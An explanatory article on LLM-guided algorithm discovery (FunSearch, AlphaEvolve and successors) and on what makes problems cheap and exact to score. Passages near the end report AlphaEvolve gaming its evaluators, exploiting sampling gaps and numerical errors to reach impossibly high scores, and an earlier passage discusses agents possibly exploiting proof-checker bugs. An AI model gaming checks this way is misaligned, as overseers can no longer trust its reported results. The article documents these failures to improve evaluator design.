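# Why automated algorithm discovery depends on cheap, exact evaluators

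## How does automated search for algorithms work?

Automated algorithm discovery is the use of computer search to find new algorithms, or new mathematical objects that a program can build. In one widely used form, *LLM-guided program search*, a large language model repeatedly writes and revises programs, while ordinary code runs each one and scores its output. The search uses these scores to select which programs to keep and build on. A *candidate* is anything the search has proposed and not yet accepted, usually a program. The *evaluator* is the program or procedure, normally written by a person, that takes a candidate and returns a score or a pass/fail verdict.

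Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor, AlphaEvolve, set the pattern for automated algorithm search. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), and Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented AlphaEvolve in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The two systems differ considerably in scale but use the same loop.

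### The loop

Before the search begins, someone writes the evaluator and a starting program. Often they also write a skeleton, which is fixed code surrounding the part that the search may change. The starting program can be trivial: for its best-known result, FunSearch began with a function that returned zero whatever the input. From there the loop runs like this:

```
database = [(start_program, evaluate(start_program))]

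repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = draw a few programs from database, favouring high scores
    prompt  = parents + instructions
    child   = language_model(prompt)
    output  = run child in a sandbox with a time limit
    if output is valid:
        add (child, score(output)) to database

return the highest-scoring program in database
```

FunSearch, for example, stores its programs in ten separate populations, called islands. To build a prompt, the system picks an island at random, draws two programs from it, and labels the weaker one version 0 and the stronger one version 1. Below them it adds the header of an empty version 2, and the language model fills in the body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that prompts with two programs worked better than prompts with one, and they suggest that the model can then spot patterns across the programs and generalise them.

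The draw leans heavily towards good programs. Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of drawing cluster *i*, with overall score *s<sub>i</sub>*, is

P<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub> / T).

The temperature T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then jumps back up. At 0.1, a cluster that scores one point higher is about 22,000 (e<sup>10</sup>) times more likely to supply a parent, and shorter programs within a cluster are more likely to be chosen. Selection this greedy can easily get stuck on a program that no small change improves, so FunSearch uses islands to limit the damage. Every four hours it wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

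The evaluator then runs the new program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks internet access and limits memory use. For the problem described next, the limits were 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. Programs that crash, exceed the time limit or return something invalid do not enter the database. The rest enter with their scores, and any of them may become a parent. Many copies of the loop run at once. A typical FunSearch experiment used 15 samplers, which query the language model, and about 150 evaluators on ordinary processors.

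### A worked example: cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in *n*-dimensional space over three elements, with no three distinct points summing to zero. Each point is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and addition works digit by digit modulo 3, so 2 + 2 = 1. The problem is to find the largest such set.

A two-dimensional example shows how the check works. There are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. For any two distinct points *x* and *y*, exactly one third point brings the sum to zero, namely −(*x* + *y*). The check therefore only has to compute the third point for each pair and see whether it is in the set. The six pairs here give (0,2), (2,0), (2,2), (2,2), (2,1) and (1,2), none of which is in the set. These include all five remaining points, so no other point can be added to the cap set.

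Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to dimension 6. In dimension 8, where there are 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 points, the record was 496 until FunSearch found a cap set of 512. Checking that set takes 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pair tests, which is trivial for any computer. Finding it by exhaustive search is infeasible, because Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3<sup>1600</sup>. That number has more than 760 digits and is roughly the number of ways to choose 500 points out of 6,561.

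FunSearch evolves a function called `priority` instead of looking through those sets directly. The function assigns a number to each of the 6,561 points, and the rest of the program, the skeleton, is a fixed greedy procedure. It takes the point with the highest priority, then repeatedly adds the next highest that breaks no rule until nothing fits. The full skeleton, printed in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), includes the pair tests. Whenever the code adds a point to the set, it pairs that point with every point already there and rules out the third point for each pair. Adding 512 points takes 0 + 1 + … + 511 pairings, which is again 130,816.

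As a result, every priority function that runs to completion produces a valid cap set, though a poor one produces a small set. The score is the number of points, so the evaluator is *exact*, meaning it determines whether a candidate meets the stated goal without sampling or measurement error. The 512 points are a *construction*, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. Here, it proves that the largest cap set in dimension 8 has at least 512 points, but it doesn't show whether 513 are possible.

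Only 4 of 140 runs reached the record of 512 points, and the results in the paper took on the order of a million samples from the language model. But the program that found the record set is short enough to read. It treats points without zeros differently from the rest, and it adjusts the priority of points whose digits match in mirrored positions. The researchers used those hints to work out an explicit description of the set as four blocks of 128 points each.

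### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

The loop is much older than language models. Genetic programming, the subject of a 1992 book by John Koza, also keeps a population of programs, alters them, and produces new ones from the high scorers. It differs from search with language models in how it alters the programs. The classical operator, which *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) uses as its baseline in comparing the two approaches, picks a random node in the program's tree and replaces everything below it with a randomly generated subtree. Someone has to decide in advance which operations the subtrees may contain, and a good choice for one problem may be useless for the next.

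A language model is trained on a great deal of human code, so its edits are far less random. To test how much this matters, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with hand-designed random mutations on a close relative of the cap set problem, where the target was a collection of 3,003 vectors. They tuned the mutations using known good programs, but no run came closer than 240 vectors to the target, even though some generated more than 50 million programs. With the language model, two of five runs hit the target after about two million programs. The random version still did better than the team had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure around it.

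AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and loosens most of FunSearch's restrictions. The user marks blocks of code anywhere in a program as open to change. The prompt can contain earlier programs with their scores and outputs, along with equations or whole papers, and the language model typically answers with search-and-replace edits instead of a complete function. Novikov and colleagues used two models together: Gemini 2.0 Flash for a high volume of suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. They compare the two systems as follows:

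| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, at most 10–20 lines | whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time per evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one CPU | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Language models | small; larger ones brought no benefit | state of the art; better ones help |
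| Content of the prompt | previous solutions only | long context and detailed feedback |
| Scores optimised | one | several at once |

This is the developers' own summary of typical behaviour, and they did not run the two systems side by side on equal budgets. Still, the rows on samples and evaluation time are consistent with each other. A search that needs a thousand times fewer candidates can take far longer to test each one, so it can tackle problems where each test requires training a small neural network.

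To test what the accumulated programs contribute, Novikov and colleagues also ran the system with evolution switched off, so that the language model received the same starting program every time. The results were clearly worse for the same amount of computation on both problems tested, fast matrix multiplication and the packing of spheres around a central sphere. Much of the method's strength therefore comes from accumulating many small improvements. The search needed 15 successive mutations to reach one of the matrix multiplication programs.

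Google DeepMind did not publish AlphaEvolve's code, and others soon built their own versions. The reason, according to *GigaEvo* (2025), is that the published description leaves many design choices unspecified. OpenEvolve, probably the most widely reused of these systems, has four modules: a prompt sampler, a set of language models, a pool of evaluators and a program database (*Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, 2026). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to look for matrices that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain forbidden patterns. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) adds a filter against near-duplicate programs, so the search wastes less effort on repeats. *CodeEvolve* (2025) combines islands with several language models, including open-weight ones. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent agents rewrite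 the programs, designing and running their own experiments.

At the other extreme, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reduces the loop to a single Python script. The script keeps an independent verifier but has no islands or program database. It stores only the current best program and calls a language model once per round. It still broke ten records for $28 on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known circle packings.

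### Why the evaluator carries the burden of truth

*Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026), which applies the loop to programs that read charts, reports that modules written by a language model frequently fail at run time because of bad imports or wrong function signatures. The system therefore runs lightweight checks on each program before using any GPU time on it. A program that runs may still contain a bad idea. Romera-Paredes and colleagues did not expect much insight from their model, which they describe as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

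Such a model is good enough because its mistakes do little harm. A worthless cap set program uses at most 30 seconds of processor time, and the system then discards it or stores it in the database with a low score, without anyone having to read it. The search can produce hundreds of thousands of bad candidates and still succeed, provided that the evaluator identifies the rare good one.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is a real improvement and that the evaluator wrongly passes one bad candidate in 1,000. The search will then collect about 100 false improvements for every real one. The false ones also enter the database with high scores and become parents, so later programs inherit whatever caused the evaluator's errors. The rarer real improvements are, the more accurate the evaluator has to be. This problem does not arise with cap sets, because the pair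 tests are always correct.

The same reasoning explains why these systems evolve code rather than written ideas. Novikov and colleagues contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, another Google system, which expresses both its hypotheses and the criteria for judging them in natural language. They argue that running code largely sidesteps the model's hallucinations, which lets the evolution continue for many steps. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, describes the evaluator as deterministic code, typically supplied by the user. A person therefore decides what counts as success, and the code applies that criterion without anyone's further judgement.

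This reliance on code also limits the method. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since it puts "tasks that require manual experimentation out of our scope". Programs can score solutions to many problems in mathematics and computer science, but they point out that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated. AlphaEvolve does accept grades from a language model for qualities such as a program's simplicity, but its developers had not optimised it to run on such grades alone. Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also describes the system as suited to problems whose solutions can be written as an algorithm and checked automatically. It then names materials science and drug discovery as fields the system could transform, though the decisive test in both is often still a laboratory experiment.

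## What makes a problem easy or hard to score automatically?

Cap sets are close to the ideal case, because the check takes moments and is never wrong. Most research problems fall short of that somewhere. Their evaluators differ in five main properties:

- *Cost* is the time and money that one evaluation takes.
- *Noise* is how much the score changes when the same candidate runs again.
- *Exactness* is whether a pass or a perfect score means that the candidate meets the stated goal.
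- *Resistance to exploitation* is how hard it is to raise the score through a flaw in the evaluator without achieving its purpose.
- *Density of signal* is whether a near miss scores better than a poor attempt.

An exact evaluator has no noise, by definition. Apart from that, a good rating on one property guarantees nothing about the others.

### How the properties come apart

Validation time varies enormously between problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Janus* that confirming AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Testing a fast-charging scheme on a physical battery cell takes about four days, roughly 500 million times as long. The matrix figure covers only checking the finished result. During the search, the evaluator also has to run the program that produces the result, and on many mathematical problems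 Novikov and colleagues gave each program a fixed time budget, such as 1,000 seconds.

An exact evaluator can also be very slow. Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which a small trusted core verifies every step of a proof. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the builders of a Lean library that confirms the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, over a large but finite range. The build took more than 240,000 CPU hours, or about 27 years on one processor. The full proof of the hypothesis was released a week later, and Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the exported proof in under 28 minutes. So the time needed for checking can depend heavily on the candidate, even when the evaluator's rules stay the same.

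The opposite combination, fast but easy to exploit, is common with *surrogates*, which predict the score that a slow or expensive evaluation would give. Liu and colleagues trained a surrogate on variants of green fluorescent protein close to the natural one, then used it to guide a search through more distant variants. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. The search ended up with worse proteins even though the surrogate was fast and gave a graded score.

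An evaluator that is exact on paper can still be exploited, because it is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the number of bugs people found in Lean's core and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to, but still recommends running several independent checkers. A physical battery test is roughly the opposite, noisy but hard to exploit. Results vary from cell to cell, but a charging scheme can only do well in a test run to failure if the cell really lasts.

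Repeating a noisy measurement and averaging the results reduces the noise but slows evaluation. *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (2026) scores candidates partly by simulating random transmissions and counting errors. The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for running times. On a machine with less timing noise, each measurement needs fewer repeats, so evaluation is faster.

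A dense score, which gives credit for partial success, matters because the search builds on partial successes. In MAX-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many of a list of logical conditions as possible, the number satisfied is a natural score. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so in 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. That was a limit of the search method and its models, since an AI wrote the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

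### Verifier's law and the Berkeley criteria

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a general rule in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). It starts from the observation that checking a solution can be much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, or much harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. According to *verifier's law*, the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it, in direct proportion. Wei breaks verifiability into five conditions:

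1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check correlates as tightly as possible with the solution's quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just accept or reject them.

Wei's example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on. The law is mainly about training a model on many tasks, whereas AlphaEvolve searches for a solution to one. Wei argues that this removes the usual worry about overfitting, since the solution to an open problem doesn't have to work on other problems. That is true of a hexagon packing, but not of a scheduler, which has to handle workloads that weren't used in the search.

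*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides some direct evidence that the gap between solving and checking depends on the task. It measured how well language models judge proposed answers. Relative to how well they solved the tasks, the models were better at checking sudoku and logic puzzles than at checking answers that depend on factual recall, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

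Cheng, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed their own criteria by applying program search to computer systems research. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), they argue that performance problems suit the method because they come with reliable tests that take few resources to run. Researchers can test whether a new scheduler is faster by running it on recorded workloads. They can also easily check that it has not dropped any tasks, and can often use a simulator instead of the real system. This first study relied mainly on OpenEvolve, and different students produced the results without extensively testing which design choices mattered.

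A more systematic follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested three search frameworks on ten tasks from networking, databases and other systems work, such as ordering database transactions and deciding when to use cheap cloud machines that may disappear at short notice. The frameworks were OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, which asks a language model to reflect on the results of earlier attempts. Each framework ran on every task with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, for up to 100 iterations, and the team ran every experiment three times, for a total of 180 runs. The searches typically took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. The cap on iterations did not equalise the number of evaluations, because GEPA uses about 6 to 11 per iteration.

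This experience led the team to three criteria for a suitable problem. *Isolated changes* fit into a small, self-contained part of the system, such as a cache manager. *Reliable evaluations* can rank candidates unambiguously on correctness and performance. Arbitrary rewrites of database queries fail this criterion because no general procedure can decide whether two queries are equivalent. *Efficient evaluations* use little enough compute to repeat thousands of times, which rules out large training runs.

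These criteria overlap with Wei's conditions and with the three that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had given for FunSearch, but none of the lists covers everything:

| | Wei | Cheng and colleagues | Romera-Paredes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | fast; many checks at once | efficient evaluations | efficient evaluator |
| Noise | tight correlation with quality | reliable evaluations | – |
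| Exactness | agreed truth; tight correlation | reliable evaluations | – |
| Resistance to exploitation | – | – | – |
| Density of signal | ranks solutions | – | rich scoring feedback |
| Form of the candidate | – | isolated changes | skeleton with an isolated part to evolve |

The empty row is the most serious omission. Wei's correlation condition doesn't rule out exploitation, because a correlation holds only over some range of solutions and the search can leave that range, as it did with the fluorescent protein. Cheng and colleagues discuss cheating at length, but they treat it as something to guard against during the search rather than as a reason to avoid a problem. They also drew their criteria from tasks they chose because good evaluators existed, so their study can't show how badly the method does without a good evaluator.

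How much compute can be spent evaluating each candidate depends on the budget. Cheng and colleagues regard hours of GPU time per candidate as prohibitive, while Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 compute-hours feasible. At that rate, evaluating a few thousand candidates takes several hundred thousand compute-hours, which Google can afford but most university groups cannot.

Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says a task must be efficient, rewardable and *resettable*, meaning that a new attempt can start afresh. The last condition is easy to overlook because software almost always meets it. Medicine often fails to meet it, since a patient who has taken a drug can't go back to being untreated.

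### Eleven problems compared

With the evaluators that researchers normally use, some typical research problems rate roughly as follows:

| Problem | Cost per evaluation | Noise | Exact? | Hard to exploit? | Dense signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing spheres around a central sphere | under a second to check | none: integer coordinates | yes: tests every pair | yes: no tolerance to abuse | partly: counts whole spheres |
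| Matrix multiplication | under a millisecond to check | none: exact arithmetic | yes: rebuilds the target | yes: an identity holds or fails | partly: counts whole multiplications |
| Formal proof | minutes to many CPU hours | none: fixed rules | yes, if the statement is right | mostly: checkers can have bugs | no: pass or fail |
| GPU kernel | seconds to minutes: compile and run | some: timings vary | partly: tests only some inputs | no: code can special-case the tests | yes: any speed-up counts |
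| Scheduler in a simulator | about a minute | low: fixed workloads | no: simplified system | partly: simulators omit things | yes: total time or cost |
| Compiler rule, for program size | minutes: rebuild and measure | none: counts bytes | yes, for the program measured | mostly: compiler blocks invalid changes | yes: every byte counts |
| Compiler rule, for speed | minutes or more: must run the program too | high compared with the gains | partly: one program represents many | mostly: same safeguard | yes, but noise hides small gains |
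| Battery charging | about four days | some: cells differ | partly: a few cells represent all | yes: the cell has to last | yes: cycles survived |
| Large training run | weeks on many chips | some: repeats cost too much | no: benchmarks replace usefulness | partly: can favour the benchmarks | yes: error falls gradually |
| Drug effects | years of trials | high: patients differ | partly: misses rare or late harms | partly: early markers can mislead | partly: visible only across groups |
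| Value of a research idea | years, if ever | high: reviewers disagree | no: no agreed standard | no: good writing can sway judges | no: few clear outcomes |

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. Its evaluator usually combines a correctness test and a timer, which have different weaknesses. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses both for code that runs on Google's own AI chips, and keeps only correct programs with high scores. The database transaction scheduler in *Let the Barbarians In* is scored by a simulator that assumes every operation takes one unit of time, so the score is easy to compute but only approximates performance on a real database.

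Faster computers would help only a little with the last two rows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives thalidomide as a case in which chemists could make a drug before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Experts may never agree about research ideas. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks where people's judgements differ. If two qualified people give the same answer different verdicts, a program that always gives that answer the same verdict must contradict one of them.

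### Testing the classification

The two compiler rows are a natural test, because the same system worked on the same kind of rule with two different evaluators. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule for function inlining in LLVM, a widely used compiler. Inlining replaces a call to a function with the function's own code, which can make the program faster or slower, and smaller or larger. Both searches began with a rule that never inlines anything, and a separate tuning program adjusted the numerical settings of each new rule.

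For program size, the search beat LLVM's hand-written rule by more than 5% in about five hours. Improving speed was much harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search levelled off at 2.4% slower than the existing rule, and with the newer Gemini 3 Pro it still had not beaten that rule after about a week. It beat the rule only when the team started Gemini 3 Pro from the best rule Gemini 2.5 Pro had found, and then by 0.61%.

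The classification predicts this order, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Chen and colleagues describe speed measurements as noisier and much more resource-intensive. Yet the size search tried 100 rules and settings in five hours, or one every three minutes. The speed search tried 40 settings in each of 100 iterations in a week, or one every two and a half minutes. Unless the speed tests ran on many more machines at once, waiting time was not the main obstacle. Noise may have been the main obstacle, but LLVM's rule for speed may also have left less room for improvement.

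The Berkeley results show that a good evaluator isn't sufficient either. A fast evaluator makes a long search possible, but the search can improve on the published method only if a better one exists. On one task, ShinkaEvolve found a way to spread work across GPUs that ran 13 times faster than a leading AI company's own code and balanced the load equally well. But on another, reducing the cost of copying data between clouds, none of the frameworks improved on the published method, although the searches took only about an hour. For ordering transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues suspect the model had seen in training.

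### Making a problem easier to score

Because the ratings describe evaluators, a problem's rating can improve when people build a better evaluator. Wei calls this front-loading the work. An answer key makes a competition math problem trivial to mark, and good test cases make it quick to check a program that would be tedious to read. *Rethinking Verifiability* likewise treats verifiability as depending on the information available, since without the key, checking the answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. It adds that parts of a problem may be easier to verify than the whole, so an AI agent could set up its own checks for those parts.

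An answer key can't help with discovering something new, because it exists only once someone has solved the problem. Researchers need to make the problem easier to score without knowing the solution. In the matrix multiplication search, Novikov and colleagues rounded every number in a candidate's output to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, which removed numerical error and made the check exact. They also scored each program on both its best result and how many of its random starting points reached that result, which made the signal denser.

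Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends partial credit. A program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8 so that the search can build on it. Partial credit gives the search more feedback but makes the score less exact. A sorting program that fails on one input in five is still wrong, so the final decision needs a strict test. *From Intents to Algorithms* (2026), which evolves rules for allocating capacity in transport networks, goes beyond partial credit by giving the language model a record of where and why each candidate fell short.

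Such preparation can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The work can also remain useful long afterwards. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a precise statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers could therefore confirm within a day that 17 million lines of code proved the right theorem.

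## Why does the search do well at mathematical constructions?

Some mathematical problems need little of that preparation, because a single example can prove part of the answer. The *kissing number* in *n* dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed the three-dimensional case in 1694. Arranging 12 spheres around a central one proves that the number is at least 12. Proving that it is exactly 12 also requires ruling out every arrangement of 13, which took mathematicians more than two centuries.

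The same imbalance holds in higher dimensions. When Georgiev and colleagues published their study, the kissing number in dimension 11 was known to lie between 593 and 868. AlphaEvolve had raised the lower bound from 592 by finding an arrangement of 593 spheres. The team could not use it to get strong upper bounds, because an arrangement doesn't prove that no better one exists.

Anyone can also check an arrangement without knowing who or what found it. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* that agents have since raised the bound in dimension 11 to 604 on EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents post and discuss solutions to open problems. Confirming this takes 604 × 603 / 2 = 182,106 distance checks. For *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026), Claude ran the searches, wrote the verification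 programs and drafted the paper. Readers don't have to trust Claude, because they can test the published arrangements with their own programs.

Rounding error is the main complication. AlphaEvolve worked with a fixed number of spheres and minimised their total overlap, but ordinary computer arithmetic rarely gets the overlap to exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total below about 10<sup>-20</sup>, because a separate mathematical argument shows that a valid arrangement then exists nearby. While working towards an arrangement of 604 spheres, the EinsteinArena agents noticed that most of the inner products between their vectors were almost whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exactly valid arrangement.

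### The 67-problem study

Georgiev and colleagues chose 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, some of them already solved. Most ask for upper or lower bounds on some quantity, and often only one of the two suited AlphaEvolve. The study summarises the results without an exact count: AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. It also reports the failures, including problems the team tried only briefly. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. A selection shows the range:

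| Quantity | Better if | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | higher | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | lower | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Energy of 282 electrons on a sphere | lower | 37147.2944 | 37147.2944 |
| Smallest distance between 200 points on a sphere | higher | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums over terms *d*, 2*d*, 3*d*, … stay within ±2 | higher | 1,160 | 380 |

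For most of these problems the team used what it calls *search mode*, in which each candidate program is itself an optimiser. The program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best construction it finds. One call to the language model can then lead to millions of attempts. Calling the model for every attempt would be far more expensive, since a conventional optimiser can try thousands or millions of times as many arrangements of points for the same money. Programs that explore broadly tend to do well early in the search, and those that make fine adjustments do well later. Search mode makes a fast evaluator even more important, because each program has to score its own attempts within the time limit.

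In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve writes one program that must produce a construction for any size *n*, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. The aim is to find a pattern that a person can read and extend. But testing a finite set of sizes can't prove that a formula holds for all of them. On a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found a program that tiled those grids optimally, but its results on other sizes were uneven.

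### The autocorrelation bound

The team used one problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, for many of its experiments because it is quick to score. Take a function *f* that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution at a shift *t* is

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

The problem is to find the largest constant *C* for which the peak of this new function is always at least *C* times (∫ f)². According to *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026), *C* determines roughly how large a set of whole numbers can be if no number can be written as the sum of two members of the set in more than *g* ways.

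A single function proves an upper bound. If its peak is 1.6 times the square of its integral, then *C* can't be more than 1.6. AlphaEvolve looked for step functions, which divide the interval into *n* equal parts and take a constant height on each. *EvoDuet* (2026), which uses the same problem as a test, gives the score for heights h<sub>1</sub>, …, h<sub>n</sub> as

C(h) = 2n · max<sub>k</sub> ( Σ<sub>i+j=k</sub> h<sub>i</sub>h<sub>j</sub> ) / ( Σ<sub>i</sub> h<sub>i</sub> )².

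With one step, the score is 2. With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the inner sums are 4, 4 and 1, and the heights add up to 3, so the score is 4 × 4 / 9, or about 1.78. This proves that *C* is at most 16/9.

The autoconvolution of a step function consists of straight segments that meet at evenly spaced shifts, so its highest point must be at one of the joins. Evaluating the formula at those finitely many shifts therefore gives the true peak.

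An explicit formula gives a bound of π/2, about 1.5708, which someone once conjectured to be the best possible. Numerical searches over step functions had lowered the bound to 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053. AlphaEvolve then reached 1.5032 after the team told it about a published method for choosing which way to adjust the steps. Beating 1.50992 cost only a few dollars in calls to a cheap language model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) then reached 1.50286 with 30,000 steps, and by May 2026 the EinsteinArena agents had reached 1.5028609.

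The lower bound needs a different method, because it has to hold for every permitted function. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, raised it from 1.28 to 1.2937. They used a larger but simpler collection that includes every permitted function, so its minimum can't exceed *C*, and a computer can find that minimum with a guarantee. Adding constraints shrinks the collection and raises the bound, but a single constraint that excludes a permitted function would invalidate the result. One AI agent proposed constraints and another looked for counterexamples. A computer check that allows for rounding error confirmed the final number, but the constraints themselves are justified by arguments that people reviewed.

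So *C* lies between 1.2937 and 1.5028609, a gap of about 0.21. Searches have lowered the upper bound by about 0.007 from 1.50992, and nobody knows how much further it can fall.

### From finite objects to general theorems

Some constructions lead to statements about infinitely many cases. A Kakeya set in a finite field is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. Each point has *d* coordinates, and arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, which was 3 in the cap set problem. The goal is to make the set as small as possible.

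Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program by the average normalised size of its sets over many large primes. In dimension 3, it found a construction that works for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. This is a small improvement on the previous bound, which had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder term.

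The evaluator could count points for any given prime, but it couldn't check every prime. The team therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size and a proof of it. Comparing the formula with the actual counts for several primes gave some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof, another Google system, then turned the argument into a Lean proof. This worked because the argument was long but fairly elementary, and Mathlib already contained everything the argument relied on.

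In dimension 4, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave the size only up to an error that grows like p<sup>3/2</sup>. Without an exact formula, the team had nothing to compare with its counts, and the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof. The mathematicians had to check it themselves, as they did in dimension 5. AlphaEvolve had found patterns in all three dimensions, but software could also confirm the general claim only in the first.

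Sometimes an existing theorem turns a finite construction into a general result. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes using AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between groups. Researchers had proved that guaranteeing a solution within a factor of 0.9883 of the best is NP-hard, and so presumably infeasible for large networks. Such proofs use a *gadget*, a small weighted network that translates a piece of a known hard problem into a piece of this one. AlphaEvolve found a better gadget with 19 nodes, which lowered the factor to 0.987. The result applies to networks of every size, but only the gadget needed a new check.

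That check was a bottleneck because brute force is slow. For example, there are 4<sup>19</sup>, or about 275 billion, ways to assign 19 nodes to four groups. AlphaEvolve rewrote the checking program to run 10,000 times faster, partly by ruling out many cases at once. The rewritten checker could contain a mistake, so Nagda and colleagues verified the final gadgets with the original brute-force program. This let them use the fast checker thousands of times during the search without relying on it to prove the theorem.

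### How the constructions fail

Many mathematical conditions apply at infinitely many points, and a program can test only some of them. If a function must be positive everywhere and the evaluator samples it at 1,000 points, the function can dip below zero between samples. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps. On the first problem they tried, a relative of the autocorrelation inequality, they allowed any function and estimated its integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that got an impossibly high score because the estimates were wrong. The team thinks step functions would have avoided this. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) has since given a better construction for the same problem, with a short finite certificate.

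In another case, AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest possible share of triangles in a network with a given share of connections. It proposed 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area underneath. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a line between two valid points can pass below it, through values that no network achieves. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to exploit these gaps, and its score beat the theoretical optimum. The team fixed the evaluator by using a proven limit on how fast the curve can rise, so that the score reflected only what the 100 networks established. They could recognise the error because the exact answer was already known. On an open problem, a modest error like this might have looked like a new record.

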